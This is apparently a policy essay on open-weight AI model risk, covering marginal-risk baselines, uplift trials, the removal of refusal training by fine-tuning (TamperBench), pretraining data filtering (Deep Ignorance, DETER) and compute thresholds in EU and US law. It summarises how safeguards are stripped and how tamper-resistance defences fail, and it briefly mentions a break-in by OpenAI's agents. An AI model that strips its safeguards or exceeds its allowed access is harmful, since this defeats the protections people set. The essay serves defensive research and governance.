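Defenders who can buy access to the best closed models should have a new ability about a year before it can run on a gaming card. Fort argues that they can start even earlier. AISLE has run its system since mid-2025 and reports using a range of models to find more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 software projects. Fort writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the defensive ability was "never locked inside Mythos in the first place". He has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells that ability, but the vulnerabilities are on public record.

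How much a one-year lead over attackers helps depends on the slowest defenders. If a software maker needs two months to find a flaw and one month to fix it, and customers take ten months to install the fix, some customers will still be exposed when attackers get local models. Large technology companies update much faster, but hospitals and small firms may never install the fix. The British finding that good practice would have stopped nearly all recent AI-assisted attacks suggests that many victims had not used the protections they already had.

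The head start is shorter for larger open-weight models, at less than five months for GLM-5.3. It is even less useful in biology. An AI model can help design a vaccine, but testing and producing one for millions of people takes much longer than downloading a model.

### When each release becomes the baseline for the next

Comparing each model with those already available can let risk grow without limit, because small increases that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable total. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem.

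Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1% a year, and a developer may release a model if it raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. Twenty-four releases follow, and each raises the risk by the full tenth.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00% | 1.10% | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| 8th | 1.95% | 2.14% | 0.19 points | 1.14 points |
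| 16th | 4.18% | 4.59% | 0.42 points | 3.59 points |
| 24th | 8.95% | 9.85% | 0.90 points | 8.85 points |

Each developer can truthfully say it added less than one percentage point, yet the risk is almost ten times as high. A fixed limit of 2% would have stopped the eighth release. The example assumes that defences do not improve. If defenders cut the risk by a tenth between releases, it would stay at about 1%.

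The American company Reflection AI's release of Beam in November 2026 shows how the baseline moves in practice. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, too large for home computers. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's risk as "Limited" in biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control, meaning that it does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models".

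In one test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 open models Reflection compared. All 13 beat the expert biologists, whose median score was below 31%. Four other open models scored within one point of Beam, so its first place did not count as added risk. In 2025 OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, and Reflection's comparison included their stronger successors.

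Marginal risk can be small by definition when the baseline is other models of similar ability. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on another open model, found that the model's results on two biology tests were at or below those of "similarly capable" open models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that organisations use several baselines, including a company's previous model and its competitors' models, and have not agreed on one.

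Closed models are a poor baseline for a different reason. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model, whereas released weights remain available. Anthropic, for example, was forced to withdraw two models in June 2026. An open release that looked harmless beside a closed model would look riskier once the closed model was withdrawn.

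The current baseline is correct for a single developer. Withholding the 24th model in the example prevents only 0.90 points of risk, because the 23rd is already on people's computers. This is why the marginal-risk argument persuades companies. But a government that sets rules for all developers affects all 24 releases, so it should compare the total risk with a fixed starting point.

Wallace and colleagues accept much of this objection. They advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because small increases across a series of releases could add up to a dangerous level. OpenAI's High threshold is a fixed limit on absolute risk, but the company sets it and decides whether a model has crossed it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with any baseline.

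### The few people an average leaves out

Reflection also ran a small trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Eight of the Kimi users and nine of the Beam users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56. Without this person, the Kimi average would have been 1.1.

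Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but its trial could not show this because it had no group working without AI. With ten people per group, the trial also could not show whether the one high score came from a lucky session, an unusually able person or a model that helps a few people a great deal.

For very serious harms, the rare person whom AI enables to succeed matters more than the average effect. Suppose one novice in a hundred could complete a dangerous project only with AI. A trial that gives AI to ten people has a 90% chance of including no such novice. Even a group of 77, the number with AI in the laboratory trial, would include none 46% of the time. A country with a million interested novices would have 10,000 of them.

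OpenAI partly addressed this problem by assuming a skilled attacker with a large budget, but its study measured how well the altered model answered test questions rather than what a skilled person could do with it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers state beforehand which attackers a test represents, by skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Hong and colleagues' result would then count as evidence about inexperienced people working alone for eight weeks, but not about a trained biologist with a year to spare.

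### When ability crosses a threshold

Removing a model's safeguards makes little difference if the model cannot do much harm, and OpenAI's test found that this was roughly true of gpt-oss in 2025. It matters a great deal once a model can carry an attack through to the end. The fact that uncensored models have done little damage for years is therefore weak evidence about more capable ones, and CFG warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe as proof of safety.

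Because errors accumulate over long tasks, the same gain in a model's scores also matters more as the model gets better. In an attack with ten steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 65% lifts the overall rate from 0.1% to 1.3%. Raising it from 80% to 95% lifts the overall rate from 11% to 60%. A developer therefore can't show that a new model adds little risk just by reporting that it is only 15 points better. The rise would be more gradual for attackers who can retry a failed step.

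Some closed models were already close to a threshold when OpenAI published gpt-oss. A month earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology and made available only through its own servers. If local models trail by about a year, some should have reached ChatGPT Agent's general level by the second half of 2026, though their weaker recall of facts may delay them in biology.

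Wallace and colleagues expected this problem. They wrote that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace. They thought developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model to do harmful tasks.

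## Safeguards that stay in the weights: the Deep Ignorance experiment

Wallace and colleagues hoped for methods that would stop users from training a model to do harm. For a local model, such a method has to work from inside the weights. Some developers publish a companion model that screens requests and replies, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs a model on their own machine can leave such a filter off. Safeguards in the weights can include training to refuse harmful requests, extra training that makes the refusals harder to undo, and gaps in the model's knowledge.

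### Why refusals do not last

Developers train a model in two main stages. Pretraining on an enormous amount of text gives the model most of its knowledge, and a much shorter second stage trains it to follow instructions and decline dangerous ones. The second stage changes how the model replies but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to discuss a toxin may still contain the facts about it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Further training can remove this safety training with little data because the model has almost nothing new to learn.

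Anthropic showed this for GLM-5.3. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presented in August, tested how general the weakness is. The study tried nine kinds of alteration on each of 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all small enough for a laptop. It scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. It counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, the test of academic subjects.

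Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one alteration. The models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller check on bigger models, Qwen3 32B, which fits on a gaming card, reached 0.88, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93. The condition about ability matters because some alterations wreck the model. Without it, the version of Qwen3 8B that looked most harmful was one whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Even retraining on harmless text, which a company might do with its own documents, weakened refusals.

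The 21 models are a narrower sample than the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* suggests when it describes them as among the most popular open-weight models. They include several versions of the same models, and five are research copies of one Llama model with extra defences. The score also rewards convincing replies, whether or not they are correct. The study is strong evidence that refusals in local models fail, but it does not show how much an altered 8-billion-parameter model would actually help a criminal.

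### Training a model to resist alteration

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to undo. Some methods simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights so that the attack achieves less. Another, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal processing. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) defines a defence as successful if the model either keeps refusing or becomes useless after an attacker retrains it, because the attacker wants a model that is both compliant and competent.

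Hossain and colleagues applied seven such methods to three models of 8 billion parameters, then attacked the results. Four of the methods made almost no difference on the two models trained to follow instructions. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7 to 9%, about the level of guessing, and the attacks still drew out harmful replies. The last, TAR, lowered the average score after an attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A Llama model to which TAR's developers had applied the method themselves resisted attacks a little better, but it scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original.

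One method cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker attack. Weaker tests like this help explain why published claims look better than later results. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), while outside testers usually need several hundred at most to undo them. A defence of that strength might protect a company whose own data contain a few bad examples, but it won't stop someone who sets out to remove the refusals.

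### Leaving the knowledge out

A model trained to refuse still has the hazardous knowledge, so a developer can try not to teach it that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology related to bioweapons. The team came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Britain's AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on ordinary text and some on text with the hazardous documents removed.

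Their filter has two stages. A simple program first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as hazardous. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the pretraining collection.

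Deep Ignorance tested the models on WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, where the model judged each answer separately and could not compare the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, the filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered model.

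The researchers then retrained the models on text of the kind the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added only after pretraining. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Adding deliberately false biology to the training data brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the vocabulary.

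In a University of Oxford announcement (2025), Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Deep Ignorance is more cautious and acknowledges that 10,000 steps of further training is not much in absolute terms. The retraining used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number used in the original training, and took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. That would cost around $70 at the $2 per chip-hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3.

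O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data is the expensive part. The WMDP text collections and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous text would probably be harder to assemble. The argument is reasonable for amateurs, but the cost would hardly stop a state. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

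In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a way to strengthen filtering. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to about a billion parameters on text with the medical documents removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

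| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

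In the largest model, medical knowledge suppressed during training took about 20 times as much work to restore. The suppression also slightly worsened the model's answers on biology, the most closely related subject the researchers wanted to keep. Suppressing knowledge in a finished model, the usual "unlearning" approach, added little difficulty at any model size.

A hundred thousand tokens is only about one book, and two million is about twenty. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood far more retraining text, but they were tested on specialist questions, which require facts. The test here was predicting medical prose, which a model can probably learn to do from vocabulary and style. Consistent with this, the two largest suppressed models still did worse on medical exam questions than the models that were only filtered, even after much longer retraining. The 20-fold gain is therefore better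 evidence that suppression helps than of how much retraining a protected model would withstand.

### What a filtered model can still do

O'Brien and colleagues also gave their models an open-book test, using 1,000 questions that Claude wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and access to the abstracts.

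A search tool can therefore put back some of what a filter took out. So can an unfiltered second model that answers the questions the first one cannot. The researchers reply that someone who can already find the right paper gains little from a model that reads it. Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since AI helped novices a great deal even though they could already search the web. But the models in that experiment knew biology themselves. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, and that the same may be true of models. A filtered model might not know which paper to look for, or notice that two papers disagree. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

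O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering works better for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents than for tendencies such as producing abuse, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. They examined models from an earlier project whose developers had filtered out toxic text, and found that these were not consistently harder to alter than unfiltered ones.

Hacking is a harder case than biology because defenders need much the same skills as attackers. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) observes that in fields with both good and bad uses, harmful and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defence as an open question. A developer who removed everything useful to an attacker would also remove much of what makes a model good at programming. Filtering the pretraining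 text also doesn't stop a developer from adding skills later, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities.

Filtering mainly addresses the risk that local models could add to the threat of biological and chemical weapons. It won't prevent the scam emails and propaganda in Puri's simulation, because these need only fluent writing, which no developer will filter out.

### Small models and large ones

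Measurements so far suggest that filtering works better in larger models, although there are reasons to expect the opposite. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, the largest model did about as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation. When they removed only the medical words and phrases, the fraction was 1/7,000. Both effects were weaker in smaller models.

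Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples from a search tool, whereas a small model needs more examples. Glarou and Jaggi's results for filtering alone contain a hint of this. Their largest model had nine times as much original training as the smallest, yet it needed slightly less medical text to catch up.

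Whether or not the trend reverses, the evidence applies more directly to local models than to much larger ones. The Deep Ignorance models had 6.9 billion parameters, close to the size that runs on a basic laptop and about a quarter of the size of Qwen3.8 27B. GLM-5.2 is more than 100 times larger than the Deep Ignorance models, so predicting how filtering would work on it requires much more extrapolation.

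Makers of small models could also use distillation, keeping a complete model on their own servers and training the downloadable one on outputs that leave out the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which this approach suppressed abilities robustly, but the models had at most 500 million parameters and were retrained for no more than 500 steps. A company that distils carelessly from an unfiltered model could just as easily reintroduce the hazardous knowledge.

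### Which developers filter

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, reusing filters from GPT-4o, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). This filtering of a real local model does not seem to have achieved much. The altered gpt-oss-120b was still about level with rival open models on most biology tests, and Casper and colleagues count the filtering as ineffective. The web browser OpenAI gave the altered model may have made up for some of the missing knowledge. The filter may also have been too loose, but model cards rarely report how much text a developer removed.

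Anthropic had partial success in its own experiment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This cut the model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by a third and preserved its useful abilities.

No developer of a general-purpose local model released in 2026 appears to have documented a filter for hazardous science. Google (2026) released Gemma 4 in April in sizes for phones and gaming cards. NVIDIA's description of the 31-billion-parameter version mentions filtering for child-abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety. "Safety" might include biology, but the description gives no details. Reflection AI removed personal data and sexual content from the training data of Beam, a larger model that later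 did so well on pathogen questions, and left more specific filtering for future models. Thinking Machines, which publishes the open-weight Inkling models, writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it is researching whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence.

Filtering is more common in specialised biology models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, exclude viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the training data for ESM3-open exclude many viral proteins. Retraining Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of its hazardous abilities, so these filters have the same weakness as text filters.

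Few developers filter their training data, even though the Deep Ignorance classifier added less than 1% to the computation. Casper and colleagues think private companies have little incentive to build safeguards into open models. A developer that filters also risks releasing a weaker model, while users who want the missing knowledge can download a competitor's. One unfiltered model of similar ability is enough to undo much of the benefit, so filtering would protect the public far better if every developer of capable open models did it.

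## Compute thresholds in EU and US law

Governments could require more of developers, few of whom voluntarily build lasting safeguards into open models. But most laws that require safety work from AI developers apply only above a compute threshold, and models that fit on a gaming graphics card generally fall below it.

### The lines as they stand

The EU uses two compute thresholds under its AI Act of 2024. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 set the lower one at 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. The Act itself sets the higher one at 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) still gave the 10^25 figure in September.

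In the United States, individual states set the thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, both use 10^26 FLOP. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with a frontier AI law. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it when he took office in 2025.

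| Rule | Threshold | Main duties of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Document the model, summarise the training data, respect copyright |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents, secure the weights |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information, report critical incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California's |
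| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans and test results to the federal government |

The EU's lower threshold covers many local models, but developers of free, open-source models below 10^25 FLOP need not supply the technical documentation. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users. EU law could therefore apply to a dangerous 30-billion-parameter model, but someone would have to notice the danger first, and by then the weights might be online. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but this doesn't remove the copies people already have.

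Under the Commission's guidelines, people who alter someone else's model take on a developer's duties if the alteration uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For the smallest general-purpose model, that is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes much less. Anthropic needed about 2,200 chip-hours to do it to GLM-5.3, and even a chip running constantly at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform only 8 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, so people who publish uncensored models will almost never trigger the rule.

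According to the National Law Review, California's law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, but its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers above the compute threshold need only publish a high-level transparency report and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law addresses catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

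No threshold appears to have changed in 2026, although California has added other rules. *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* (De Boer) describes a scheme for certifying independent AI auditors, with a registry that must be running by January 2029. The state also announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the thresholds need updating.

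### How much computation a local model takes

A rule of thumb gives the computation for pretraining:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

To predict one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations per weight per token. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes

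6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is less than a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold (10^25 FLOP) and about 3% of California's (10^26 FLOP). Training would take about 2 million chip-hours on Nvidia H200s running at 40% of peak speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the price implied by Anthropic's figures for altering GLM-5.3, that would cost about $4 million. On the same assumptions, training would cost $14 million at the EU threshold and $140 million at California's, not counting staff and failed experiments.

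Only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model count toward its training compute, so a design that runs quickly on a phone also takes little computation to train.

| Model | Tokens | Pretraining computation | Share of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 3% |
| 8 billion, dense | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 7% |
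| 32 billion, dense | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 29% |
| GLM-5, assuming 39 billion active | 27 to 28.5 trillion | 6.3 to 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 63 to 67% |

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report for an earlier Z.ai model, puts that model's training text at 27 trillion tokens, while *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives 28.5 trillion. The estimate of GLM-5's training compute assumes that it has as many active parameters as GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3, the strongest hacking model anyone can download, started from a similar base, it may also fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Later training would have had to add about 50% to the base model's compute to cross the threshold, and Z.ai has not published a total.

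The laws count computation beyond pretraining. California's figure includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Even so, the 32-billion-parameter model would need further training equal to about two and a half times its pretraining computation to reach 10^25 FLOP.

### Three ways under a threshold

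Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of about sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, slightly less than the 32-billion-parameter model in the example. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article that supports thresholds, cites an older, slower estimate in which better algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months. At that rate, the same reduction would take almost four years. At either rate, a fixed threshold would not hold for a decade.

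Distillation lets a developer benefit from a large training run without repeating it. The EU's count includes the generation of synthetic data, which would cover a teacher model's outputs, but this adds little to the total. A teacher with 39 billion active parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating a trillion tokens takes 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which adds less than 3% to the student's 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Act's examples of what to count do not include the computation that trained the teacher.

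New York's legislature recognized this gap, and the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation. That clause would not have covered the $4 million model in the example. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Distillation also weakens limits on chips. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that those developers have stayed close to the frontier by distilling American models on a large scale and exploiting loopholes in export controls.

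Post-training, the stage after pretraining, can make the same base model much more capable. According to Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from post-training. Its score on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. On ExploitGym's 869 tasks, the number of working exploits it built within six hours rose from 39 to 130. Z.ai calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" because it grew faster than the company expected.

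The surprise matters for the law because a developer can estimate computation before training starts, but Z.ai could not foresee this ability even after pretraining had finished. The EU and California both count the computation used in post-training, so post-training creates no formal loophole. But GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 could easily fall on the same side of every threshold and still differ greatly in what they let an attacker do.

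Closed models show the same pattern. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that laboratories pause at agreed levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on Anthropic's behalf that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the main part of post-training. According to Radar Digital, he was concerned that developers under such a limit would do more reinforcement learning.

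### Frontier models below 10^26

In the same post, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that the figure includes post-training. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that because Kaplan said only "most", Anthropic's largest models could still exceed 10^26 FLOP, and he guesses that they do.

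Thresholds therefore miss some frontier developers' models as well as small open ones. In California, a developer with one model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, but it does not have to produce a release report for a model below that threshold, however capable the model is. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that relying on 10^26 alone had left out the Hugging Face incident, the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer.

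Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. If he is right, this is a rare case of a company asking for a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, but outsiders can't check because the other laboratories keep their training computation secret. A 10^25 threshold would probably cover most frontier models again, but it would still not cover the 32-billion-parameter model.

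### Thresholds as a filter

Defenders of thresholds expected them to measure danger only roughly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a filter that should trigger further scrutiny, and recommends having a way to update it. Computation suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training and inspectors can verify it afterwards. A compute threshold also spares universities and small companies, whose training runs cost far less. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, grants that regulating capabilities would be more direct. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, so governments use computation as a stand-in.

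Pilz, Heim and Brown answer the objection about better algorithms in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They distinguish an access effect, which lets more people reach abilities previously limited to the leaders, from a performance effect, which lets everyone do more with the computation they already have. If algorithms become six times as efficient, a developer with 3 × 10^24 FLOP can match last year's models trained with 1.8 × 10^25. A developer with 10^26 can reach what would have taken 6 × 10^26, a level no earlier model had reached. The leaders therefore still reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones. If they look for dangerous abilities and report them, everyone else has time to prepare before those abilities spread.

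Mythos Preview arrived 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights, which fits this account, and the measured lag for gaming cards suggests about a year's warning for models that run on them. However, Anthropic chose to give the warning about Mythos Preview, and a less careful company could have said nothing. California's law is meant to make warnings more dependable. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as letting companies design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check what they say. This only works if the leading models are above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's disclosure puts that in doubt.

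The argument also depends on computation remaining the leaders' main advantage. If a small laboratory finds a much better training method and keeps it secret, a new ability could first appear in a model below every threshold. Belfield concedes that significant algorithmic improvements would greatly weaken his case for regulating by computation. He assumes that only a few companies can pay for frontier training runs, and the $4 million example shows that many more can pay for a model that trails the frontier.

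In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing, so lawmakers had little scientific basis for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. She notes that some small models have outperformed much larger ones, and that giving a model tools, or more time to reason before it answers, improves its results without adding any training computation. She would prefer thresholds that move with the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk.

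Hooker has been right about the numbers, as the gap between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 shows. Her objection is weaker against using a threshold to pick out frontier models, since the biggest spenders still build most of the strongest ones. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it catches only a few frontier systems. That would keep the filter working, but to catch local models with the same hazardous ability, the threshold would have to fall about sixfold a year. After two years, California's threshold would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a company with $4 million to spend would be subject to it. After four years it would be below 10^23, and a university group could cross it for about $100,000.

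A single compute threshold cannot both give governments early warning about frontier models and cover abilities that have already proved dangerous. They could use a high threshold for the first purpose and a different rule for the second.

### Testing what models can do

Capability tests could be that different rule, since they apply to models of any size. Puri's simulation of harm campaigns found that ordinary workloads can need more computation than harmful ones, and Puri prefers capability tests for this reason. Belfield objects that test results come too late, but this objection is weaker for open-weight models. A closed model may do harm as soon as its developer uses it internally, or a thief may steal it. Most of the danger from an open-weight model begins with publication, so a test between training and release is early enough for that risk.

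The result depends on how much computing the testers let the model use. AISI reports in *More compute, more capability* that evaluations normally cap the computing an AI agent may use, and that modest caps understate models' hacking ability. A developer could therefore pass a test by choosing a low cap. Home users can generate text only as fast as their gaming card allows, but they can leave it running for weeks.

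Testers must also examine a version of the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Toh and Jain propose checking whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate retraining, but *TamperBench* results suggest that almost no current local model would pass.

No agency can test every altered copy, since public repositories host millions of models. Toh and Jain suggest three measures, in increasing order of cost and accuracy: training computation, general benchmarks, and tests for specific dangers. Any one of them could move a model into a stricter category, so a model trained with little computation would still face scrutiny if it did well on the benchmarks. This seems the most practical way to use training computation for local models, because a general benchmark costs very little to run on a model that fits on one card. Qwen3.8 27B, which came within a point of GLM-5.2 on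 a general index, would have been an obvious candidate for closer testing.

They recommend open weights for teaching models with deliberately limited abilities and only hosted access for models near the frontier. Models in between could be open or restricted. As the frontier advances, a model once limited to hosted access can move into the middle category without becoming any less dangerous. To prevent this, regulators would have to define the categories by absolute ability.

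### Duties on large developers

Another approach is to regulate companies by size. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combines company size with training compute. It would cover developers that trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to hire an independent evaluator and publish a risk report every six months on every model they serve to customers and any riskier ones they use internally.

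Such a rule could address local models better than a threshold applied to each model. Google, for instance, makes frontier models as well as Gemma 4, and its duties as a large company could extend to its small models at little extra cost. The rule would need explicit wording to cover small models, since Anthropic's proposal requires full documentation only for models above the threshold, and a company does not "serve" weights that people run at home. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the general case for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), arguing that a company's practices matter more to safety than the properties of any one model.

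A start-up that distils a good 30-billion-parameter model for a few million dollars would meet neither of Anthropic's size conditions. Regulators could lower the revenue limit, but that would burden the small companies it exists to protect. Anthropic accepts that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall, and says a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

### Review before release, and the gap in the American version

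Governments could also require developers to submit models before publishing them. Belfield describes a "release gate", where a regulator reviews independent tests and decides whether a model may be released. Requiring approval has drawbacks, however. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead, because that leaves room to experiment and ties rules to demonstrated risks.

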